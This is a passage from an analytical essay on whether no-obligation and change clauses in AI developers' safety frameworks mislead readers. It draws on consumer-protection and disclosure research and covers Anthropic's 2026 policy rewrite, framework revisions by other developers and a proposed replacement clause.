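The disclaimer Kim tested closely resembles the wording that New Jersey's highest court recommended to employers, and respondents did not have to search a handbook for it. Even a plain, visible disclaimer may therefore fail to correct a mistaken belief. The survey covered one metropolitan area, and some respondents may have described the law as they wished it were. But in *Norms, learning, and law*, Kim (1999) reports very similar answers from workers in New York and California. Kim suggests that common employer practices create a norm against dismissal without cause, and that workers do not easily tell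 this norm apart from an enforceable right.

Surveys of web users suggest that a document's title can also mislead people. *Internet Privacy Public Opinion* (2014), a page by the US privacy organisation EPIC, reports a Pew survey in which 52% of internet users thought that a company with a privacy policy keeps all the information it collects confidential. In a similar survey in 2003, the figure was 57%. *Let's Retire the Phrase 'Privacy Policy'*, by the communication scholar Joseph Turow, reports that most Americans in a national telephone survey believed that a website with such a policy would not share their information without permission. *Persistent Misperceptions* (Turow, Hennessy and Draper, 2018) traces this misunderstanding from 2003 to 2015.

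Turow told Pew Research Center that many people "simply look at the label" and assume that a privacy policy protects their privacy. The title "safety framework" might have a similar effect, though these surveys did not test it.

People sometimes guess correctly what a document says without reading it. *The No Reading Problem in Consumer Contract Law* (Ayres and Schwartz, 2013) tested what Facebook users expected the site's user agreement to contain. The users were right about many provisions but expected a few to be more favourable than they were. Similarly, a subscriber to the invented developer's product might correctly guess that the company can revise its framework, but not that it has released a model in breach of that framework.

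### Noticing a disclaimer is not enough

Courts and the FTC give considerable weight to a disclaimer's prominence. *The Effect of Consumer Testimonials and Disclosures on Ad Communication* (Hastak and Mazis, 2003), a study for the FTC, tested notices that were more prominent than usual. Hastak and Mazis showed 200 users of dietary supplements a promotional letter, and most also received a booklet of 18 testimonials about breathing problems, low energy and pain. Four of the six groups saw a boxed notice in bold 14-point type at the bottom of every page of the booklet. The bluntest version warned that the testimonials "do not prove our product works".

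When the researchers asked what ideas the material communicated, only one of the 132 people who had seen a notice mentioned it. When they asked directly about a notice, between 27% and 48% of each group correctly recalled its message. The notices also did not weaken the advertising. Among participants who saw no notice, 85% thought the material claimed or implied that the product reduced breathing problems, compared with 79% to 90% of those who saw one, depending on the wording.

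Each group had only about 35 people, so the study could have missed a modest effect. Most participants were 60 or older. One notice also had to counteract 18 testimonials, and a single promise in a safety framework might be easier to qualify.

Research on supplement labels has found something similar for a notice that people see regularly. Most US supplements carry small print stating that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has not evaluated their claims. *Supplement Disclaimers Make Little Impact*, in Tufts Health & Nutrition Letter, summarises a review of 11 studies. The review found that consumers mostly ignore the notice and wrongly believe the government vouches for the products. *Dietary Supplement Intake, Adverse Effects, and Reasons for Use*, a 2026 review of research on military personnel, cites a study in which 38% of supplement users believed the law requires proof of safety.

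The medical marketing publication MM+M reports that people who saw the FDA notice thought a supplement was about as safe as control groups did. Many people dismissed the notice as "a mandatory statement of liability protection". That reaction is even more reasonable for a no-obligation clause, because such a clause does concern liability.

The FDA notice's position may contribute to the problem. *A content analysis of marketing on the packages of dietary supplements* (Hua, Granger and colleagues, 2021) found no FDA notice on the front of any of the weight-loss and muscle-building supplement packages it examined. Short claims can also convey more than they state. *Label Statements and Perceived Health Benefits of Dietary Supplements* (Assadourian, Peterson and Navar, 2025) randomly assigned 4,403 US adults to see different labels for fish oil and an invented supplement. People who saw phrases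 like "heart health" were more likely to believe that the product prevented or treated heart conditions. This result concerns the effect of the claims, not of the FDA notice.

### Why a specific fact works better than a warning

Hastak and Mazis (2004) found a more effective kind of notice in a larger study, *Effects of Consumer Testimonials in Weight Loss, Dietary Supplement and Business Opportunity*, based on 1,624 interviews in shopping malls across the United States. One set of participants read advertisements for an invented weight-loss programme. In some versions, five customers claimed to have lost between 24 and 36 pounds each, and in others between 48 and 72 pounds. The table shows how many participants thought the advertisement suggested that new users could expect to lose at least as much as the least successful customer.

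| Notice in the advertisement | Customers lost 24–36 pounds | Customers lost 48–72 pounds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 69% |
| "Results not typical" | 75% | 55% |
| Based on a few people; similar results unlikely | 76% | 48% |
| The average user loses about 10 pounds in three months | 38% | 15% |

The two general warnings significantly reduced expectations for the larger weight losses but not for the smaller ones. Even for the larger losses, about half the participants still took away the customers' message. The notice giving the average loss worked considerably better in both versions.

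Participants also gave their own opinions. Among people who read about losses of 24 to 36 pounds, 67% of those who saw no notice expected new users to lose at least 20 pounds. The share was 66% with "Results not typical" and 46% with the notice that gave the average loss. Even the most effective notice therefore left many people expecting at least twice the average loss. Each group had only about 65 people, so small differences between the percentages may be due to chance.

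A likely reason for the difference is that the average gives readers a figure to use in place of the customers' figures, which "Results not typical" does not. By the same reasoning, an admission that safeguard Y might be missing should change more readers' expectations than a no-obligation clause would.

People may also accept a warning without applying it. *Disclaiming the Future* (Asay and Hales, 2018) tested the cautions that US companies attach to predictions about their business. According to CPA Practice Advisor's *Forward-Looking Statements Still Mislead Investors, Despite Disclaimers* (2018), 241 people recruited online valued the shares of an invented drinks company on a scale from 0 to 100, then read a press release in which the company reported disappointing earnings but predicted improvement. Half the releases included a 120-word warning against placing "undue reliance" on the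 predictions.

The warning lowered participants' average rating of the information's reliability from 5.36 to 4.86 on a seven-point scale. But when they valued the shares again, their estimates fell by about the same amount whether or not they had seen the warning, so the reliability ratings alone would have made it look effective.

Asay and Hales suggest writing such warnings in plain English and attaching them to specific predictions, but their experiments only compared a standard warning with no warning. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Rethinking Cautions Accompanying Investment Predictions* (2023), which summarises a study of corporate disclosures and court opinions, argues that these warnings commonly list events that could upset a prediction, most of which investors should already know about, but do not alert investors to predictions that are insincere or lack a sound basis. Similarly, readers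 cannot tell from a change clause whether the company ever planned to follow the policy.

### How fine print discourages complaints

The disclaimer did not protect investors when they valued the shares, but it made them feel less wronged after a loss. In their second experiment, Asay and Hales asked 200 people to imagine that the press release had led them to invest more and that they had lost money. Some participants also learned that management had probably known its predictions were false or misleading. CPA Practice Advisor reports that these participants rated their entitlement to compensation on a seven-point scale at 4.35 if the release had no disclaimer and 3.86 if it had one.

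The effect was much larger in a study of consumers who had signed contracts without reading them. *Consumer Psychology and the Problem of Fine Print Fraud* (Furth-Matzkin and Sommers, 2019), a draft of an article that the Stanford Law Review published in 2020, describes four experiments. In a typical scenario, a car salesperson promises a loan plan without fees. The buyer later notices a $2.99 charge on every payment and finds it disclosed in the contract.

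In one experiment, 100 people said what they would do if a salesperson had lied to them and they had not read the contract. When the contract disclosed the fee, 73% would simply have accepted the fee and 10% would have sought legal help, compared with 15% and 57% when the contract did not mention it.

Another experiment, with 151 people, included a version in which the seller did not lie. When the contract disclosed the fee, the seller's deception made no significant difference to how bound people thought the buyer was. Deception may have had more effect on whether they would take action. In a scenario about a phone plan advertised as unlimited, 52% of participants would have taken action when the seller had lied, compared with 25% when the seller had not. For a car loan and a mortgage, the difference was only three percentage points.

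People became more willing to sue when they learned that the law might let a misled buyer out of the contract. But Furth-Matzkin and Sommers conclude in the published abstract that this information did not completely counteract the effect of the fine print. Participants were also less certain about the law than the other experiments suggest. Even among those given no legal information, 62% answered that a misled buyer might be able to get out of the contract.

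These results support Holmes's suggestion that a disclaimer may deter people from suing regardless of its legal effect. The comparison with a safety framework is imperfect. The buyers had signed contracts whose fine print disclosed the fee they were complaining about, whereas subscribers do not sign the framework, and a no-obligation clause does not disclose that safeguard Y is missing. Subscribers might therefore feel less responsible for missing the clause. But a subscriber who reads "This document creates no obligations" after the June release could still wrongly conclude that they have no grounds for complaint under consumer law. A company or regulator should not take a small number of complaints as evidence that few customers were misled.

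### Why workers and buyers make opposite mistakes

Kim's respondents thought the law protected them more than it did, and most still thought so after reading a disclaimer. The car buyers in Furth-Matzkin and Sommers's experiments underestimated their protection, assuming that fine print bound them even when a seller had lied.

Differences in fairness judgments do not fully explain the conflict. Only 32% of lay participants in the first car loan experiment thought it fair to make the buyer pay, yet 84% expected a court to require it. If they had assumed that the law matched their sense of fairness, as Kim's workers seem to have done, far fewer would have expected the buyer to lose.

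The buyer's signature may be part of the explanation, because people may blame a buyer who had a chance to read the terms. Kim's workers, by contrast, had not agreed to the sentence in the manual. Consumer Law & Policy Blog's *Wilkinson-Ryan Article* quotes psychologist and law professor Tess Wilkinson-Ryan's observation that people see contracts as serious moral obligations but have to take them lightly in everyday commerce. A small fee may also seem easier to accept than the loss of a job. None of these studies compared the two situations directly, so the explanation remains uncertain.

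Supplement users overlooked a boxed notice while car buyers took fine print very seriously, probably because of when each group read it. Someone looking through an advertisement has little reason to study its qualifications, but someone facing an unexpected charge looks for the rule that permits it. The hypothetical developer's clause could therefore have almost no influence on subscribers in March and considerable influence in June. The employee might react more like Kim's workers and continue to believe that the developer could not lawfully punish them for reporting the breach.

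### How far the findings apply to journalists, officials and investors

Legal training seems to help. In their first experiment, Furth-Matzkin and Sommers compared 57 lay people with 57 students and alumni of Harvard and Yale law schools. In the legally trained group, 51% thought a court would make the buyer pay, compared with 84% of the lay group. The groups differed in many ways besides training, and the experiment did not include a safety framework.

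General education helps less. On Kim's six most revealing questions, people with some graduate education answered correctly half the time, compared with 35% of the time for people without a high school diploma. Only 18 respondents had any graduate education, so the first figure is imprecise.

Officials who read frameworks for their work are less likely than subscribers to overlook a clause, and many can ask a lawyer what it means. The evidence that fine print discourages complaints also applies poorly to them, since an official can investigate a developer without a personal claim against it. Journalists don't need a legal claim to publish a story either. But a journalist who writes from a company's announcement may never read the disclaimer on the framework's last page, and could repeat the framework's promise to many readers without it.

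Asay and Hales did not test professional investors, so their results apply best to individual investors. Professionals may give less weight to a company's predictions, but even they cannot take into account a breach they have not heard about.

### An experiment on safety frameworks

A useful experiment would test whether a clause changes readers' factual expectations separately from their beliefs about the law. Researchers could give participants a short extract from the invented developer's March framework and randomly assign them to one of five versions:

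- **No promise.** The extract describes threshold X but does not mention safeguard Y, to measure what people expect anyway.
- **Promise only.** The developer promises not to release a model above threshold X without safeguard Y.
- **Clause on the last page.** The promise is the same, and the last page states that the document creates no obligations.
- **Clause beside the promise.** The same clause appears in bold directly below the promise.
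- **Specific disclosure.** The developer writes below the promise that it may release a model above threshold X without safeguard Y.

The main outcome would be participants' estimate, from 0 to 100, of the chance that the developer's next model above threshold X will have safeguard Y on the day of release. Participants would separately say whether customers could take legal action if the safeguard were missing. Suppose the average estimate was 80 with the promise alone, 78 with the clause on the last page and 50 with the specific disclosure. The clause would have barely changed what participants expected, even if they understood that it limited customers' legal rights.

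If individual estimates typically vary by about 25 points around the average, researchers would need roughly 400 people in each group, or 2,000 in total, for an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference between two groups. They could repeat the experiment with journalists, officials and professional investors. These people are harder to recruit, but 100 in each group would be enough to reliably detect a difference of about ten points.

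In a second stage, the researchers would tell participants that the developer had released a model without safeguard Y, and let them reread the framework. Participants would then choose whether to cancel, complain to the company, report it to a regulator or do nothing. If more people did nothing after rereading the version with the clause than after rereading the promise alone, that would mean fine print deters people even in documents that nobody has signed. Because people may overstate their willingness to act, a stronger test would give them a real subscription and record whether they cancelled it.

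## What the clause reveals about a company's intentions

A clause saying that a policy is not legally binding usually reveals little about whether the company means to follow it, because sincere and insincere companies both have reasons to include one. A company that plans to comply may still fear lawsuits over honest mistakes, and its lawyers may put the same paragraph in every document they review. The clause is stronger evidence of weak intent when it is unusual for that kind of document, or when the company adds it at a suspicious time.

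### The arithmetic of a common clause

Suppose that 90% of companies that mean to comply with a policy include a no-obligation clause, and that 95% of companies that do not mean to comply include one too. Seeing the clause then multiplies the odds that a company does not mean to comply by 95/90, or about 1.06. If the clause is missing, the odds that the company means to comply double, because 10% of companies that mean to comply omit it, compared with 5% of those that do not.

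The table applies these rates to 100 companies, 60 of which mean to comply.

| Group | Mean to comply | Do not mean to comply | Share that mean to comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| All companies | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| Policy has the clause | 54 | 38 | 59% |
| Policy lacks the clause | 6 | 2 | 75% |

Seeing the clause lowers a reader's estimate of the company's good intent by about one percentage point. Leaving it out raises the estimate by 15 points, but only eight of the 100 companies do so.

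The percentages are invented, and the calculation assumes that every company either means to comply or does not. Many companies probably mean to comply as long as it does not cost too much. The calculation also assumes that companies do not react to how readers interpret the clause. If customers began to favour policies without the clause, insincere companies could delete it, and its absence would become less informative. Its absence would still be somewhat informative if those companies expected deleting the clause to lead to more lawsuits.

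The rates also depend on the kind of document. No-obligation clauses are common in staff handbooks, but the Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta safety frameworks do not contain one. If 5% of sincere AI developers and 15% of insincere ones used such a clause, seeing it would triple the odds of bad intent. All four frameworks contain a change clause, so its presence does not help a reader choose between those developers.

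### Routine drafting and suspicious timing

A clause is probably routine if it was in the first version of the policy and matches the wording in the company's other documents. It is more suspicious if the company added it after people started relying on the policy, or shortly before doing something the policy prohibited. A clause that contradicts what managers or sales staff tell people is also suspicious, since the company may want those people to believe the promise and overlook the disclaimer.

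In the invented case, the developer published its clause on 1 March together with the promises, so the clause is weak evidence of its intentions. Its deletion of a promise on 10 June is much stronger evidence. Suppose that 2% of companies that mean to follow their policies would delete a promise within two weeks of breaking it, compared with 20% of companies that don't mean to follow them. The deletion would then multiply the odds that the developer did not mean to follow its policies by ten. A reader who initially put that probability at 40% would raise it to 87% because of the deletion alone, and to 88% after also considering the clause.

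Even that result would not prove that the developer lied in March, since the developer might have changed its mind in May. The result would be better evidence of how the developer will treat its next promise.

### The case for and against revisable promises

Holden Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy, is a prominent defender of revisable policies. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a personal post about the rewrite, he points out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy. He told a critic that people should expect a completely new kind of risk management framework to change dramatically. He argues more broadly that developers know too little about future models to choose permanent rules wisely.

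Anthropic (2026) adds that flexible goals let it publish more. It calls the goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap "nonbinding but publicly-declared" and says they give the public much more detail than existing laws require. *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that publishing voluntary policies helps outsiders judge whether a developer's precautions are adequate, but that such policies cannot replace regulation.

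The opposing view is that a company can use a revisable promise to win trust and then drop it when it becomes burdensome. Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion forum LessWrong, makes this argument about Anthropic. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), which collects many of the criticisms, quotes Habryka as saying that Anthropic's senior employees "benefitted hugely" because the policy made working there socially acceptable. Mowshowitz agrees that Anthropic broke promises that people had relied on. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI companies, says he never believed the policy.

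Both sides could accept a clear disclaimer. In the LessWrong discussion of Karnofsky's post, one critic drafted the statement they thought Anthropic should have made. It described the policy as an internal document released "for the sake of transparency" and disclaimed any promise about how Anthropic would treat the policy in future. The critic complained that Anthropic had let people believe in a firmer commitment.

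### Commitments that became vaguer

If the freedom to revise a framework leads companies to publish more detail, new versions should tend to be more specific. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found some that were less specific. It scored twelve developers' frameworks against 65 criteria, many adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. A company that adopted the group's best practice on each criterion would have scored 54%.

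Two of the developers, xAI and Google DeepMind, revised their frameworks during the study. In February 2025, xAI committed to having outside experts test its safeguards. By August, it said only that it "may" give such experts unredacted versions of its publications. It also replaced a commitment to notify law enforcement "immediately" with a statement that it "may notify" them.

Google DeepMind initially defined one threshold for AI research partly with an example, which was doubling the pace of progress seen from 2020 to 2024. In the next version, it referred only to a substantial acceleration from "historical rates". It also replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function", so outsiders could no longer tell who was responsible for the decision.

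Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for these changes, but they caution that a company can simplify its public text while keeping or improving its internal practice. Two companies' revisions are also too few to establish how often commitments weaken. They do show that a change clause allows a company to remove detail as easily as add it, and that a reader cannot tell a correction from a weakened commitment unless the company explains the change.

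### The same voluntary promises, very different records

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined whether companies could show that they had kept promises they could break without penalty. Between July 2023 and July 2024, 16 companies agreed to eight commitments on subjects including safety testing, security and public reporting. The researchers divided these into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched what each company had published by the end of 2024 for evidence that it met them.

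The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored 83% and Apple 13%. Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, the numerical values a company would need to keep secret to stop others from copying its model. The average there was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

A zero means that the researchers did not find enough public evidence, which does not prove that a company broke its commitment. Companies have good reasons to keep security measures secret. Apple had also joined only five months before the evidence cut-off, and some of the other companies did little model development, so the commitment on model weights hardly applied to them.

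All 16 companies had accepted the same voluntary terms, so the word "voluntary" cannot explain the gap between 83% and 13% in how well they documented their work. A reader who distrusted them all equally because of that word would have missed this difference. The results are also evidence against the idea that voluntary promises are worthless, although the study could not determine what the companies would have done without them.

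### Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026

Anthropic's policy rewrite is the best-documented case of a developer withdrawing a major safety promise. The earlier policy implied that the company would pause training or release if it could not keep catastrophic risks at an acceptable level. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that implication and turned some demanding future protections, including security strong enough to stop governments from stealing its models, into recommendations for the whole industry.

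Anthropic gave three main reasons:

- **Unclear thresholds.** Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that they were safe. But those tests could not establish that the risk was high, and longer laboratory studies finished only after more powerful models had appeared.
- **Little government action.** It had hoped that evidence of danger would persuade governments to act, but they had given priority to competitiveness and economic growth.
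- **Protections beyond one company's reach.** The research institute RAND had described its highest security standard as "currently not possible".

Anthropic could have defined its future safeguards so loosely that complying would be easy, but it said this would have undermined the intended spirit of the policy. An Anthropic executive, quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, gave a more commercial explanation, saying that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

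In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund compare three courses open to Anthropic. The first was to keep the promise and pause, which Anthropic believed would leave less careful developers in the lead. The second was to keep the promise but use an escape clause, in a footnote to the old policy, that allowed weaker safeguards if a competitor lacked equivalent ones. This would have given Anthropic a reason to understate how much risk its own models added. The third was to drop the promise and explain why, which Williams and Freund prefer to keeping commitments that the company would not follow.

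They still see a drawback to Anthropic's rewrite of its policy, because a company that breaks an explicit promise to pause attracts scrutiny from the public and perhaps regulators, whereas one that publishes a report admitting to high risk may not. Other developers could also cite Anthropic's example when weakening their own policies. The AI Safety Newsletter's *Department of War, Anthropic, and National Security* describes the rewrite as part of a wider trend of developers weakening safety commitments as the profits at stake grow.

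The strongest criticism concerns what Anthropic's staff had told people about the old policy. Habryka says that employees told him on more than a dozen occasions that it bound the company as Ulysses was bound to the mast. When a critic complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the company, replied that the conditions were "very clear". Hubinger later said he had meant that the policy set out clear lines, not that the lines would never move. Karnofsky concedes that people could easily get the impression that the commitment was binding, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

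The episode gives each side some support. Anthropic announced the change openly, gave reasons, kept its existing protections and added regular reports on risk. But critics say that people had chosen careers and decided whether to support the company partly because of the old promise, and an explanation in 2026 could not undo those choices. Anthropic lost some trust when it withdrew the promise, but it had already benefited from that trust for more than two years.

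The change clause would not have helped a reader predict which promises would last. Under the same clause, Anthropic introduced the stronger protections it had promised for models that might help people make biological weapons, and later abandoned the implied promise to pause. The main difference was the burden of acting alone. Anthropic says this burden was reasonable for the protections, while a pause might have let its competitors overtake it. A reader who wants to know whether a promise will last can therefore ask how great a burden it would be to keep if no competitor did the same.

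### Better evidence than the clause

A company's rules for changing its policy are better evidence of its intentions than the clause that permits changes. They are especially useful when they would cause more trouble for a company that plans to break its promises than for one that plans to keep them. For example, publishing a list of deleted promises would take a sincere company a few hours but could badly embarrass an insincere one.

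| What to check | Stronger evidence of good intent | Weaker evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | People who do not run product launches can refuse a change | The executives who approve launches also approve changes |
| Notice | The company publishes a change before it takes effect | Readers find out afterwards |
| Change log | It lists each deleted promise and the reason | It summarises only the main changes |
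| Outside review | An independent reviewer sees the evidence and publishes conclusions | The company assesses itself |
| Staff reports | Staff can reach the board anonymously and have protection from retaliation | Reports go only to the manager responsible |

Many developers had promised little of this when Stelling and colleagues scored their frameworks. Only OpenAI and Naver, a South Korean internet company, scored well for oversight by a board committee. Seven of the twelve developers scored zero for internal audit. Anthropic and G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, each scored 90% for letting staff raise concerns, while most developers scored 10% or less. The scores measure what companies wrote, and a company under little commercial pressure may find it easier to write ambitious rules.

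Anthropic's yearly outside review covers only whether the company followed its procedures, so a good result would not show that its safeguards worked. The company's risk reports receive independent review only in narrow circumstances, and Williams and Freund write that Anthropic will otherwise be "grading its own homework".

A change log can also omit an important change. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its fourth level of safeguards by the time its models reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that the company had released a model under the third level without fully keeping that promise. Anthropic's main version history did not mention that it had dropped the promise, although a marked-up copy linked from the same page did. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that its current one set capability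 thresholds for the fourth level. The original promise had also covered detailed early-warning tests, which the current policy lacked.

Anthropic promises to publish a new version of its policy no later than the day it takes effect, but none of the four main frameworks sets a minimum notice period, such as 30 days. A developer could easily distinguish itself by promising one. Notice gives staff and customers time to object or leave, and makes it harder for a company to rewrite a rule in the same week it wants to break it.

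### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October to offer shares to the public, is worded much more cautiously than the company's public statements about safety. L.A. Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) quotes its warning about the goal of developing AI for humanity's benefit: "We cannot assure you that we will achieve our Company Purpose". Anthropic also says there can be "no assurance" that its efforts to reduce catastrophic risks will succeed.

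Such warnings are weak evidence of bad intent because US companies must disclose risks when they offer shares, and they have a strong legal reason to be thorough. According to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, risk factors take up 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's filing, compared with 38 pages in the filing by SpaceX, which owns xAI. The greater length could mean that Anthropic takes the dangers more seriously, that its lawyers were more careful, or both.

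Investors learn more from the more specific statements. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release. An investor who had assumed fixed rules decide each release would learn that executives' judgement plays a large part. The company also says it cannot guarantee that it will identify every capability it should restrict, and warns that its models may improve too quickly for it to adopt adequate safety measures. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* concludes from the filing that Anthropic will not slow the development of frontier AI on its own, which is consistent with the February rewrite.

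*Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) reports that, in an earlier draft of its prospectus, Anthropic called the returns on its safety spending unclear and did not disclose the amount. Separately, the company had said that safety work used about 6% of its AI research computing power in a sample week in July. That figure is more useful than a general assurance because readers can compare it with later figures and with those of other companies.

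The filing also affects how much weight to give to approval by the board, which has a committee on safety and risk. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains that an independent trust will elect a majority of Anthropic's directors, while the seven founders hold 50.1% of the votes on many other matters. Ordinary shareholders will therefore have little power to make Anthropic either keep or drop a safety promise. Under Delaware law, Anthropic must balance investors' interests with a public benefit, although experts quoted in Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* say it has wide leeway in deciding how to measure that benefit.

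### A better clause for the invented developer

The invented developer could replace the disclaimer on its last page with the following text, which should appear on the first page:

1. **Practice.** "Every model we have released meets this framework. We will correct this sentence before releasing one that does not."
2. **Plan.** "We aim to publish an outside test of safeguard Y by 31 December. We may miss that date, and will report it here if we do."
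3. **Commitment.** "We will not release a model above threshold X without safeguard Y."
4. **Commitment.** "We will not punish staff for reporting a suspected breach of this framework. Later changes will not affect reports they have already made."
5. **Changes.** "We will weaken a commitment only with our board's approval and after 30 days' notice, on this page and by email to staff. The change will apply only to models we release after that. We will keep the old text online and explain the change."
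6. **Legal rights.** "Statements 1 to 3 are not part of our contract with customers. Customers keep their rights under consumer law. Staff may enforce statement 4."

Under this text, the developer would have had to give notice by 2 May to release the model without safeguard Y on 1 June. If it had given notice on 10 June, the change would have taken effect on 10 July. The employee's report of 2 June would still have been protected after that date.

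Each choice has drawbacks. Someone must check every model before release to keep the first statement accurate, and a mistake could lead to a deception claim. If the developer labels the outside test a plan, it is protected if it misses the date, but readers will trust the date less. An insincere company could also label everything a plan, although readers would see how little it had promised.

The notice period could delay a launch. If the new model would increase the developer's monthly income of $800,000 by 10%, waiting a month would cost $80,000. Competitors would also learn of the launch in advance, and potential attackers would learn that a safeguard would be missing. Because the clause covers only changes that weaken a commitment, the developer could still fix a security problem immediately. Since changes apply only to future releases, its engineers may have to follow different rules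 for older and newer models.

The promise to staff would make it riskier for the developer to dismiss anyone who had reported a breach. It would need good evidence of another reason for the dismissal, even if it had since ended the protection for new reports.

The sentence about customers' contracts reduces the developer's risk of contract claims, which could reach $200,000 for one month if every subscriber proved a $5 loss. But it also makes the safety commitment less reassuring, and omitting it would be a stronger sign of good intent. A developer that can accept neither that risk nor the 30-day delay could relabel the third statement as a plan, but it should then remove "We never release a model before it meets our safety framework" from its sales page.
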